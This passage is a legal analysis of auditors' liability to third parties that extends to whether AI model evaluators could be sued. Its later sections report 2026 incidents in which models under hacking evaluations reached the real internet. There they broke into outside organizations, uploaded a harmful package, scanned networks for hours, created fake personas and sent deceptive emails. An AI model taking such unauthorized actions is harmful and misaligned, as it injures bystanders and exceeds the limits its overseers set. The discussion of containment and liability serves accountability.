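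The bank's case matches the last example, so the bank loses again. But if the company had said in March that it wanted the audit to support a $100 million loan, that alone would probably have created a duty.

Under this rule, liability depends on whether the auditor had notice of the transaction. A firm that knows about a $100 million loan can charge more, check more or decline the work, but it cannot set its fee to cover a risk it doesn't know about.

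### New Jersey's experiment

The New Jersey Supreme Court gave people who rely on audits much more protection in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). It held that an auditor owes a duty to everyone it should reasonably foresee receiving the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose. The court saw no reason to treat accountants more leniently than other suppliers of goods and services. It expected liability to make audits more thorough, and noted that firms could apparently insure against similar claims under securities law.

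The bank would win under this rule, because companies routinely show their accounts to lenders, but an investor who got the same accounts from a friend would lose. This limit is hard to justify on principle, since the auditor can foresee both routes and controls neither.

In 1995 New Jersey's legislature replaced the rule with one close to New York's. *The Privity Law* (1995), by the NJCPA, the state's society of accountants, reproduces the text. The statute requires the accountant to have known that a specifically identified claimant would receive the work for a specified transaction, and to have expressed to the claimant, by words or conduct, that it understood the claimant intended to rely on the work. For a bank, the statute also mentions a written acknowledgement, which the NJCPA treats as an additional requirement.

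The New Jersey Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *Cast Art Industries, LLC v. KPMG LLP* shows how much the change mattered. Cast Art, which made collectible figurines, merged with its rival Papel in December 2000. Its lender had insisted on seeing Papel's audited accounts before advancing $22 million. Papel had been booking sales before it shipped the goods, and the merged company failed. A jury found KPMG, Papel's auditor, negligent, and the trial court entered judgment for $38.1 million.

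The Supreme Court rejected the claim. KPMG had agreed to the audit in November 1999, months before Cast Art became interested in Papel, so it did not know of the merger then. The evidence suggested at most that KPMG later learned that Cast Art needed the accounts, but the statute required KPMG to have agreed to that use.

### California and England choose

Arthur Young audited Osborne Computer, maker of the first mass-market portable computer, and gave a clean opinion on its 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of $69,000. A partner delivered 100 printed copies of the opinion to the company. Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983. The investors' expert witness found more than 40 faults in the audit and put the true result at a loss of over $3 million. One of Arthur Young's own senior auditors had identified $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and recommended warning Osborne's board about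 its weak controls, but his superiors did not warn the board.

In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), a majority of the California Supreme Court overturned a jury award of about $4.3 million against Arthur Young. The jury had cleared the firm of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but found it professionally negligent. The majority held that only the client can sue an auditor for carelessness in the audit itself. People in the Restatement's limited group can sue for negligent misrepresentation, a separate claim that requires them to prove that the report contained a false statement and that they justifiably relied on it. Anyone the auditor could reasonably foresee relying on the report can still sue for fraud.

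The court also considered New York's test and found no stated reason for requiring conduct that links the auditor to the reader. An auditor who knows exactly which loan the audit is for has already had fair warning, so that criticism seems right. The requirement does make disputes easier to settle, because a meeting or a letter is easier to prove than what an auditor knew.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached a similar position in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990) by considering the purpose of an audit. Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical manufacturer, and then taken the company over. It claimed that Fidelity's audited profit of £1.3 million should have been a loss of more than £400,000, and that the auditors should have foreseen a bid because the share price had collapsed. The judges assumed the facts Caparo alleged and ruled only on whether the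 auditors owed it a duty of care. They held that company law required the audit so that shareholders could exercise their collective rights at the general meeting, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. The auditors therefore owed Caparo no duty, either as an outside investor or as an existing shareholder buying more.

Auditors can still take on a duty of care by speaking to the buyer directly. Huntley and Mirchandani (1996), in *Liability of auditors*, pointed to *ADT v BDO Binder Hamlyn* (1995) as proof that *Caparo* will not always protect auditors. An audit partner had met a prospective buyer shortly before a takeover and confirmed that he stood by the accounts. The court awarded the buyer £65 million plus interest.

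The table applies each rule to the bank's $100 million loss, and then to two variations on the facts.

| Rule | Firm knew nothing of the loan | Company had told the firm the audit was for a $100 million bank loan, without naming the bank | Firm also met the bank and confirmed that it could rely on the opinion for the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, near-privity | No claim | No claim | Claim |
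| Restatement § 552, and California | No claim | Claim | Claim |
| New Jersey, 1983–1995 | Claim | Claim | Claim |
| New Jersey since 1995 | No claim | No claim | Claim, if the firm agreed to that use and acknowledged it in writing |
| England | No claim | Uncertain | Claim |

### If the bank had bought bonds

Federal securities law gives some investors a better claim. An ordinary bank loan is usually not a security, so suppose instead that the company raised the $100 million by selling the bank newly issued bonds. Suppose also that the audited accounts were part of the registration statement, which a company files with the SEC before a public offering.

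Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the bank would need to show that the audited accounts contained a material untruth. It would not have to prove that the firm was careless or, usually, that the bank itself relied on the accounts. The firm avoids liability only by proving that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the accounts were true. The California Supreme Court observed in *Bily* that the firm can estimate this exposure in advance. It knows that the public will read its opinion, that only people who acquire the securities can sue, and that damages cannot exceed the amount of the offering.

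Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers anyone who bought or sold a security, including bonds resold many times since the offering. But the investor must prove much more. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), customers of a Chicago brokerage had put money into high-yield accounts that its president had invented. He had a rule that nobody else could open his mail, and the customers argued that a careful auditor would have discovered the rule and then the fraud. The Supreme Court held that a defendant must have intended to deceive, so carelessness was not enough. It left open whether recklessness was enough, but federal appeals courts have since held that it is, generally defining it as an extreme departure from ordinary care that comes close to knowing the truth.

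Under Rule 10b-5, the bondholding bank would lose if the firm had merely chosen a poor sample of invoices, but it would have a good case if the firm's staff had noticed that the invented sales had no invoices and the partner had signed the opinion anyway.

### Dividing the $100 million

Proving that the audit firm owed the plaintiff a duty of care does not settle how much the firm must pay. The amount may still be in question if, for example, a jury finds the company's managers 80% responsible for the loss and the audit firm 20%, and neither the managers nor the company can pay anything.

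Under joint and several liability, the traditional rule, the bank can collect the whole $100 million from any defendant. The firm may then claim $80 million back from the others, but that claim is worthless if they are bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, which many states have adopted in some form, the firm owes only its own $20 million share, and the bank bears the rest.

Since 1995, federal law has used a compromise for Rule 10b-5 defendants who did not knowingly break the law. A reckless firm owes its own share plus part of what the others cannot pay. For a large investor, the extra amount is the firm's percentage of the shortfall, up to half of the firm's own share. Here the firm's 20% of the $80 million shortfall is $16 million, but the limit is $10 million, so the firm pays that plus its own $20 million share, for a total of $30 million.

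| Rule | Firm pays | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $100 million | $0 |
| Rule 10b-5, reckless firm | $30 million | $70 million |
| Proportionate liability | $20 million | $80 million |

A firm that knowingly took part in the fraud remains liable for all the damages, as does a firm that loses under Section 11, even if it was only careless. Many states would also reduce the bank's award for negligence if the bank had been careless itself, for example by ignoring warnings about the company's debts.

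### How firms limit what they might owe

An engagement letter can cap the firm's liability at a multiple of its fee, exclude some kinds of loss, or send disputes to arbitration. These terms bind the client but not the bank, which never agreed to them. They are also unavailable for audits subject to the SEC's independence rules, because the SEC does not regard a firm as independent if the client has agreed to cover the cost of the firm's own negligence. British law allows a company's shareholders to approve a limit on what the auditor owes the company, but the limit must be fair and reasonable.

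A firm can try to limit its liability to third parties by naming the report's intended readers and warning everyone else not to rely on it. Under the Restatement, this helps define the limited group to whom the firm may be liable. In the Scottish case *Royal Bank of Scotland v Bannerman Johnstone Maclay*, a bank sued a borrower's auditors. The judge refused to dismiss the claim, partly because the auditors had known that the bank would receive the accounts and had not disclaimed responsibility to it. British auditors then adopted a general disclaimer, and their reports now commonly state that the firm accepts responsibility only to the company and its shareholders as a body. If a firm includes this disclaimer but then reassures a bank in a meeting, the reassurance may outweigh the disclaimer.

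Firms also buy insurance, which typically covers defence costs and damages up to a limit and excludes deliberate fraud. Insurance also helps relying parties, since a small uninsured firm may be able to pay very little of a judgment.

Some countries cap auditors' liability by statute. Germany raised its caps in 2021, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed with €1.9 billion missing. An auditor who was merely negligent owes at most €16 million per audit of a company whose securities trade on a regulated market, and at most €1.5 million for most unlisted companies. The caps do not apply to intentional wrongdoing or, in audits of those traded companies, to gross negligence. Under the statute, auditors are liable to the audited company and its affiliates, so a lender needs a different legal basis for its claim, which German courts accept only in limited circumstances.

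### Lawsuits and discipline

In 2006 Grant Thornton wrongly advised Manchester Building Society, a British mortgage lender, that it could use a particular accounting method for contracts that protected it against changes in interest rates. The firm then signed clean opinions on the society's accounts for several years. When the mistake came to light in 2013, the society no longer had enough capital to satisfy its regulator, and it paid more than £32 million to get out of the contracts. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held the firm liable but halved the damages, to about £13.4 million, because the society had also been careless.

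Discipline is meant to protect the public from bad auditors, and a regulator does not have to prove duty, reliance or loss. In May 2024 the SEC penalized BF Borgers, a Colorado firm, and its owner after finding that their audits and reviews, which were used in more than 1,500 filings, did not meet PCAOB standards. Staff had copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and the SEC permanently barred both from practising before it. The firm's listed clients had to find new auditors.

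A state board can also suspend or revoke an accountant's licence even when no client has complained of a loss. For a small firm that may be worse than a damages award, because insurance can pay damages but cannot restore a licence. A board can therefore discipline an accountant for careless work that no relying party could sue over. This doesn't help the bank that lost $100 million unless the investigation uncovers evidence of fraud that the bank can use.

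### The case against wide liability, and the reply

The majority in *Bily* feared that liability to every foreseeable reader would be far out of proportion to an auditor's fault. Managers write the accounts and decide who sees them, and the auditor forms an opinion in limited time on evidence the managers supply. When the company fails, the auditor is often the only defendant with money left. The judges also doubted that investors rely on audits as much as they later claim. Osborne's backers expected the company to dominate personal computing and might have invested even if they had known of a $3 million loss.

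They also expected wider liability to do little for the quality of audits. Auditors might do extra work that protected them in court without making the accounts more accurate, or stop serving young companies, which fail often. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest American accounting firm, blamed lawsuits when it went bankrupt in 1990. The California Supreme Court quoted an economic argument that deterrence depends on how much more likely a careless firm is to have to pay than a careful one. If a careless firm has a 50% chance of losing a lawsuit and a careful one has a 10% chance, care reduces the risk by 40 percentage points. If a wider rule raises those chances to 80% and 60%, care reduces the risk by only 20 points, although the firms pay out more.

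The court's last argument was that lenders can protect themselves by contract. A bank with $100 million to lend can demand collateral, commission its own audit, or refuse to lend until the firm agrees in writing that the bank may rely on its opinion. The argument is persuasive for the bank and for Cast Art, which had its own lawyers, investment bankers and accountants during the merger. It is much weaker for a small supplier that ships goods on credit and has no bargaining power over its customer's auditor.

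Justice Joyce Kennard, dissenting, replied that the exposure is uncertain but limited, because accounts become obsolete within a few years, only people who relied on them can recover, and a company can borrow only so much. Her best argument is that when managers falsify the company's accounts, the auditor's failure to notice does not usually harm the client, so under a narrow rule the auditor may face no lawsuit, however careless it was. This argument is especially strong in New York, where *Kirschner* later restricted claims on behalf of the bankrupt company too. She also thought that auditors need the threat of outside claims to counter pressure from the clients who pay them.

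Neither side had good evidence. Kennard asked whether audits were more expensive or harder to get in New Jersey than in New York, and answered that nobody knew. She suggested that if New Jersey's broad rule had caused serious harm, the legislature would have repealed it. The legislature did repeal it three years later, but the NJCPA writes that it spent "countless hours and considerable resources on lobbyists" to get the new law, so the repeal is better evidence of accountants' influence than of the rule's effect on audits.

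Kennard proposed limiting how much an auditor owes instead of who can sue. A legislature could cap an auditor's liability at a percentage of the client's reported net worth. At 10%, a firm that approved a reported net worth of $400 million would owe at most $40 million, however many lenders sued. Germany's fixed caps are a cruder version of this. Proportionate liability also weakens the majority's complaint about fault, since a firm that was 20% to blame for the bank's $100 million loss would pay $20 million even if the other parties at fault were bankrupt. But proportionate liability would not stop a hundred other lenders from suing over the same opinion, which is why Kennard's cap would apply to the audit as a whole.

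## Whether anyone could sue a model evaluator

A model evaluator can harm people by publishing a wrong finding that others believe, such as that a model cannot break into computer networks. It can also do damage while testing, as happened in 2026 when models under test broke into the systems of organizations that had no part in the tests. Someone harmed by a wrong finding has to prove that the evaluator owed them a duty of care and that the finding changed what somebody did. Both points are much easier to prove when the evaluator's own testing did the harm.

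No leading case concerns a model evaluator. Lawyers would have to argue from cases in which people sued the bodies that had tested or certified ships, fire extinguishers, shoes and breast implants.

### The developer

The developer is usually the only claimant that has a contract with the evaluator. It can lose money if the evaluator misses a flaw and the developer has to withdraw a model and compensate customers, or if the evaluator reports a danger that does not exist and the developer delays a profitable release.

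A developer that sued an evaluator for missing a flaw would probably lose. AISI offers its feedback without warranties of accuracy, and a commercial evaluator can put a similar term, or a cap on damages, in its contract. American courts have also been reluctant to treat inspectors as guarantors. Classification societies are private bodies that survey ships against technical rules, and owners need their certificates to trade. In *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), a cruise ship hit a rock and sank shortly after a society had certified it. The owner claimed $264 million from the society, which had charged $85,000. An appeal court rejected the claim and treated the gap as strong evidence that the parties had not meant the society to bear such a risk. METR could make the same argument more strongly because it charges nothing.

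A developer that sued over a false alarm would face other obstacles. In *Roofire Alarm Company v. Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc* (1960), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a company's suit against UL, the product-testing body. The First Amendment would also help an evaluator that published its finding. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), a magazine review had said that the sound of instruments wandered "about the room", when it had only seemed to move along the wall between two loudspeakers. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine because Bose had not proved that the magazine knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A leading AI company would probably have to meet the same standard. Calling a finding an opinion is not a complete defence, because under *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) a claimant can sue over an opinion that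 implies false facts.

The developer's strongest claim would be for breach of confidentiality. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect newspapers from a suit for breaking a promise to keep a source's name secret. An evaluator could therefore face more legal risk for publishing a true and important finding in breach of its nondisclosure agreement than for carelessly publishing a clean report.

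### Investors and business customers

People who lose only money would face the rules that protect accountants from lawsuits by readers they did not know about. Suppose a fund invests $200 million in a developer after reading a favourable evaluation on the open web. Under the Restatement rule that most American states follow, the evaluator would be liable only if it knew that its work was meant to support that investment or one much like it. A public post does not meet that condition. METR's disclaimer of formal oversight would also make it harder for the fund to prove that it reasonably relied on the evaluation.

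Securities law could change the answer if the developer sold shares to the public. Section 11 covers auditors and any other expert who consents to being named in the registration statement as having prepared a report used in it. An evaluator that consented would be as exposed as an auditor, but it can avoid that risk by refusing.

A business customer is closer to the product but has a similar problem. Suppose a logistics company buys a coding agent after reading a clean report, and the agent deletes its shipping records. The company might rely on section 311 of the Restatement, which covers false information that leads to physical harm. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a woman was injured when she slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor in new shoes that carried Good Housekeeping magazine's seal. She alleged that the publisher had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. The California Court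 of Appeal let her sue for negligent misrepresentation because the publisher had sold its endorsement to persuade people to buy.

The judges rejected two defences that an evaluator might try. The publisher argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was mere opinion, but the court disagreed because the publisher had presented itself as a disinterested party with superior knowledge. The publisher also argued that the seal promised only a refund or replacement, but the court held that this promise did not limit what it owed for an injury. The court refused, however, to hold the publisher to the stricter rules that apply to manufacturers. A later California case, *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), ruled for a magazine that had only carried an advertisement.

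The logistics company would have difficulty suing because nobody was physically injured. The law firm Severson summarizes a case in which a shopper complained that a certifier had falsely approved chickens as humanely raised. She could not use section 311 because she had suffered no physical harm, and the rule on financial loss covers only a limited group of readers. Whether deleted data counts as physical harm to property is unsettled. Many businesses could do better by suing the company that sold them the agent, unless the sales contract excludes the loss.

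### A patient who never read the report

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. The developer releases the model, a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient suffers lasting injury because staff cannot see her records. She has no contract with anyone involved and has never heard of the evaluator.

Her best argument is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which deals with people who carelessly perform a service for one party and so injure another. A Tennessee Supreme Court judge noted that the vast majority of American jurisdictions apply it to careless inspections. In *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998), the California Supreme Court set out five elements, which the patient would have to prove:

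1. The evaluator undertook to provide a service to someone else, here the developer.
2. It should have recognized that the service was necessary to protect third persons.
3. It did not use reasonable care.
4. Its carelessness resulted in physical harm to the patient.
5. The carelessness increased the risk of that harm, or the evaluator had taken on a duty that the developer owed to the patient, or the harm happened because the developer or the patient relied on the evaluator's work.

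Many of these cases depend on what the service covered. In *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (2003), the family of a man who had repaired small appliances for more than 35 years, and died with a cancer caused by asbestos, sued UL because it had certified such appliances. The California Court of Appeal rejected the claim because UL had tested for fire, electric shock and sharp edges and had never undertaken to assess the medical risks of asbestos. An evaluator that tested only for cyberattacks would likewise owe nothing to someone harmed by a model's medical advice. The patient meets this requirement only because the evaluator examined the danger that hurt her. A precise account of what the evaluator tested therefore protects it better than a general disclaimer.

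A firm that agrees only to test and report to its client may also have no duty to warn others. In *Reeser v. NGK North America, Inc* (2011), an engineering firm had measured a Pennsylvania plant's beryllium emissions into the air in 1971 and 1982, and both times found them well above the federal limit. It told only the plant's owners. A neighbour who had lived nearby for decades said that the dust had given her an incurable lung disease. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania held that the firm had agreed to test and report to the owners, not to warn the public. It drew on a ruling about the same plant by a federal appeal court, which had said that a claim of careless testing would have been different.

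An evaluator that finds a dangerous ability and tells only the developer is in much the same position as the engineers, but it is more likely to be liable if it publishes only part of what it knows. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school districts had written glowing references for a former employee while knowing of complaints of sexual misconduct against him. Another district hired him, and a student there alleged that he had assaulted her. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue over the misleading references, although it would not have required the districts to write any. In Tennessee, by contrast, a claimant needs an affirmative misstatement and cannot sue for misrepresentation over a mere failure to disclose, according to the Tennessee Courts' *Supreme Court Does Not Extend Home Inspector Liability to Third Parties*. A report that praises a model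 after the developer has redacted the worst result could be a half-truth of the kind the California court condemned.

The patient can probably show that the evaluator should have recognized its work as necessary for public protection, because evaluators often give public safety as the reason they exist. *Artiglio* is the strongest precedent against her. Women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the toxicity of silicones for the implant maker, which it half owned. Most of that research dated from the 1940s and 1950s, the first implant operation took place in 1962, and Dow Chemical never tested the implants themselves. The court found the connection too remote. An evaluator usually tests a particular model weeks before its release, so it would struggle to argue that the danger was remote.

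To prove carelessness, the patient would need experts, and there are no settled standards for testing models. Her physical injury would count as harm, but the hospital's lost revenue would not. A property owner can sometimes succeed. *Dekens* describes a plumbing association that continued to approve a brand of plastic pipe for about eight months after tests had shown that the pipe fell short of the association's standards. A Sacramento apartment complex installed the pipe and suffered serious damage, and the court held that the association owed a duty to the complex's owners.

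### Did the clean report make things worse?

Judges disagree about what it means to increase a risk, and the patient's case could depend on the answer. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), an extinguisher exploded and injured a man who was helping to fight a fire in a Virginia apartment building. UL had approved the design, and the county's fire code allowed officials to rely on that approval. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware compared the danger with what it would have been had UL taken reasonable care. By that measure a careless approval increased the risk, and the court sent the claim to trial instead of dismissing it. It did not decide whether UL was liable.

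In *Myers v. United States* (1994), a case about federal mine inspectors, another appeal court compared the danger with what it would have been if nobody had inspected. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 0.5% if an evaluator tests the model carefully, and 2% if nobody tests it or an evaluator carelessly misses the danger. The careless evaluator raised the risk by 1.5 percentage points by the *Hempstead* method, but did not raise it by the *Myers* method. Under *Myers*, the patient would have to show that the clean report caused people to drop other precautions. If the developer skipped its own tests because of the report and the chance rose to 3%, she would satisfy both courts.

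The patient could instead argue that the evaluator had taken on a duty that the developer owed her. AISI tries to prevent this by leaving the release decision to developers, and METR disclaims formal oversight, but that may not be enough in every jurisdiction. Severson describes a 2018 California ruling that an employer's safety consultant can owe a duty to the workers without taking over all the employer's safety obligations. The California Court of Appeal treated this as a question that the state's highest court had not yet answered.

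The patient's other option is to show reliance. She did not rely on the report herself, but the rule also accepts reliance by the developer. She would need internal documents showing that executives released the model because of the report, and they may have set the release date before the evaluator finished. Even then, the evaluator could argue that the criminal would have used another company's equally capable model. A criminal's deliberate act does not always break the chain of causation, and it may not here, since a cyberattack is exactly what the test was meant to predict. But the patient would still have to rebut a good deal of speculation about what would have happened otherwise.

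### Implants, ships and small planes

European courts have faced these arguments in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to women around the world. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had approved the company's quality system after visits it announced in advance, and the company hid its use of the silicone. After the manufacturer collapsed in 2010, thousands of women sued TÜV, which still had money.

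The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but must act when evidence suggests that a product breaks the rules. It left the question of damages to national courts. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim later that year, while a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. A model evaluator's liability would be similarly uncertain, because a model released worldwide can injure people in many countries, whose courts may also disagree.

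English judges have distinguished between property damage and personal injury. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a classification society's surveyor let a ship with a cracked hull continue after temporary repairs, and it sank with its cargo. The House of Lords held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care, partly because shipping law already divided such losses between owners and carriers. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal let an injured passenger sue the inspector who had certified a home-built aeroplane as fit to fly. The plane could not lawfully have flown without that certificate. No evaluator has such control over a model's release, so the patient's case is weaker than the passenger's. It would be stronger if the law required a favourable assessment before release.

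### Disclaimers and empty pockets

A disclaimer cannot bind a patient who never agreed to it, but it can help prove what the evaluator undertook to do. In Britain, under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot use a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and the Act counts a government department's activities as business. So AISI's refusal to warrant its feedback could not defeat an injured person's claim if a court decided AISI owed her a duty.

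Free speech would protect an evaluator less against a suit by the patient than against one by the developer. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia and needed liver transplants. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, partly because such a duty would discourage publishing. The evaluator would cite *Winter*, and the patient would cite *Hanberry*. Because the evaluator wrote the report itself and claimed to have done the tests, its report is more like the seal in *Hanberry* than the encyclopedia, but the evaluator earns nothing from sales of the model. A court could reasonably decide either way.

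Claimants who win may also recover little of their losses. An evaluator with $5 million in assets and no insurance can pay no more than $5 million, whether the harm amounts to $10 million or $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make it more careful about the largest risks. Claimants would mostly sue the developer, which made the model and has far more money, and might add the evaluator only to get its files. Even an evaluator that wins such a case has to pay its lawyers and hand over internal messages.

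### Suing a government institute

A patient who sued CAISI would be suing the United States. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence roughly as if it were a private person, with exceptions, including one for misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple overpaid for a house after a careless federal appraisal, and the Supreme Court held that the misrepresentation exception barred their claim. The same exception would bar most claims by investors and customers who relied on a wrong CAISI finding.

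Another exception covers discretionary functions, meaning choices that involve policy judgement. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a two-month-old boy had caught polio from a dose of oral polio vaccine he took in 1979. His parents alleged that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving safety data that its own rules required, and that another had approved a batch that did not meet its standards. The Supreme Court unanimously let them sue. It reasoned that officials have no discretion when a statute, regulation or policy tells them exactly what to do, and that the exception protects only judgements of the kind that involve public policy.

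CAISI's work is mostly protected because its staff choose which dangers to test for and how much effort to spend. But if a binding protocol required staff to test every model with its safeguards off, and an employee forgot, the patient could argue that she was in the same position as the boy's parents. Because the White House has not released its testing framework, a claimant might not know whether such a requirement existed until a court ordered the government to disclose it. *Berkovitz* also gives governments an unfortunate reason to keep their testing rules vague. A contractor is not a federal employee under the Act, so a private partner such as Scale AI would need its own defences.

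Britain has no equivalent list of exceptions. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the government liable for its employees' negligence, and anyone suing over AISI's work would sue the department it belongs to. But British courts rarely hold public bodies liable for failing to protect people from harm that others cause. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018) the Supreme Court explained that a public body is liable, like anyone else, if it causes the harm itself or has taken responsibility for the person. AISI would argue that it neither harmed the hospital patient nor took responsibility for them. That argument is much weaker if a test run by AISI causes the harm.

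### When the test itself does the damage

Irregular, an Israeli security company, runs hacking tests for AI developers. It builds simulated networks and lets a model try to break into them. In some of these tests the model could reach the real internet, and real organizations suffered harm.

The public learned about it in stages. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in late July, and that Google was the last to disclose, in September. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. According to Lowenstein's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected.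 In one incident, the model uploaded a harmful package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it.

According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them. Such organizations cannot claim compensation until somebody tells them what happened, and nobody has yet written down how soon an evaluator must tell them.

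The parties broadly agreed on the cause. Anthropic's instructions had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, and OpenAI blamed Irregular's misconfiguration. Irregular told Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that these were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and that it had "no current open issues". It declined to say whether other clients had been affected. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reported that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later attributed the failure to human error and time pressure. He said the company had fixed the problem the same day.

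Others put more blame on the developers. AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* relays an investigation by the publication Effort, which concluded that Anthropic and Irregular bore all the responsibility and that some models had scanned outside networks for as long as 34 hours. If this second-hand account is right, the failure may go beyond one employee's wrong setting, because 34 hours of unnoticed scanning would suggest that nobody was watching the test. The developers could arguably have watched it too.

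An organization that a model broke into would have a simpler case than the hospital patient. It would not need section 324A, because people who run a dangerous activity generally owe care to those it may foreseeably injure, and Irregular's models were trying to break into computers. Lahav's public explanation would be useful evidence of carelessness. Recovering the loss would be harder, because most victims of a brief intrusion lose staff time and pay consultants, and many American courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial loss.

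The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, lets victims recover such costs, typically once they reach $5,000, but only if someone intended unauthorized access. Irregular and the developers meant the models to attack but believed the targets were simulated. No court has settled whether a model's own apparent intention counts.

The harm in AISI's incident was easier to foresee than the harm in Irregular's, because AISI had knowingly accepted some risk to outsiders. Martin reports that AISI had allowed the models internet access when Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake online personas, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to real developers. AISI would argue in its defence that realistic tests are worth some risk. Bloomberg reports that both Lahav and AISI have argued that controlled access to realistic online environments, including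 the internet, may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities. A court would then ask what AISI did to control that access. An American victim suing Britain in an American court would also have to overcome foreign-state immunity, which has its own exception for discretionary functions.

Little is publicly known about actual claims. In August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular did not answer Martin's questions about whether affected organizations were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch. A company that had compensated a victim privately would have little reason to announce it.

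### Contracts, insurance and the bystander

Security testers normally work under a contract that lists the systems they may attack and gives them written permission to do so. It may also cap the tester's liability and include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. The terms between Irregular and the four developers are not public, but they cannot bind an outside organization. A developer can permit attacks on its own systems, but not on someone else's website, even if that website shares a name with the simulated target, as in OpenAI's case.

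The developer's contract with Irregular would decide who bears the loss once the outsider has its money. If Irregular had promised to indemnify the developer for Irregular's mistakes, the developer could pay the outsider and recover the money from Irregular. If the contract capped Irregular's liability at its fee, the developer would bear any loss above that amount.

Irregular had raised $80 million from investors, so it could probably pay modest claims, but smaller testers would depend on insurance. Many professional liability policies exclude deliberate or criminal acts, and an insurer might argue that a break-in falls under that exclusion even though no human intended to harm a real target. Policies also often exclude obligations that the policyholder accepted only by contract, which may include an indemnity. Cyber policies mainly cover intrusions into the policyholder's own systems. Insurers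 have also asked governments to let them exclude AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow this. They also want governments to require explicit AI cover from their frontier AI suppliers. That requirement would protect the public better if it also applied to the suppliers' testers.

### Safe harbors that leave no one unpaid

Some testers need protection from developers. Deb Raji said in Stanford HAI's article that outside auditors who work without a company's permission have no legal protection, although their findings have exposed real harm. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. The US Justice Department has told its prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the anti-hacking law, but that policy does not prevent private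 lawsuits. A safe harbor, a rule that protects people who meet stated conditions, could prevent those lawsuits.

The incidents of 2026 make a broad shield from liability harder to defend, because a tester that acts in good faith can still injure outsiders. Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted" safe harbors that protect good-faith research and auditing "while avoiding a liability gap", and only for auditors who follow established best practices. A liability gap is a loss that the injured party cannot recover from anyone. Suppose a test causes an outside company $300,000 of damage, and a court finds the tester 60% responsible and the developer 40%. The tester has only $50,000 and no insurance. If the developer owes only its own share, the company cannot recover $130,000 of its loss.

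| Rule | Tester pays | Developer pays | Outside company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor, each pays only its own share | $50,000 | $120,000 | $130,000 |
| No safe harbor, each owes the whole loss | $50,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Safe harbor for the tester, developer pays only its own share | $0 | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| Safe harbor for the tester, developer takes over the tester's share | $0 | $300,000 | $0 |

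A safe harbor creates a gap only if the law excuses the tester without making anyone else responsible for its share. The table's first row also has a gap because the tester cannot pay, even though it has no protection. Making the developer liable for both shares would close both gaps and give developers a reason to hire careful testers. This would not work for a researcher who tests a public model without the developer's knowledge, since the developer would be paying for risks it never accepted. For those researchers, it seems better to shield them from the developer's claims and leave outsiders' claims unchanged.

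The condition about best practices is harder to satisfy, because evaluators have few agreed practices to follow. Irregular has said it is writing a white paper on how to contain cyber tests, but a company whose own tests failed should not set the terms of its own protection. An independent body could require testers to confirm before each run that the model cannot reach the internet, limit it to listed targets, watch it while it runs, and tell affected outsiders within days. A tester that left the network open would then lose its protection, and the outside company could sue.

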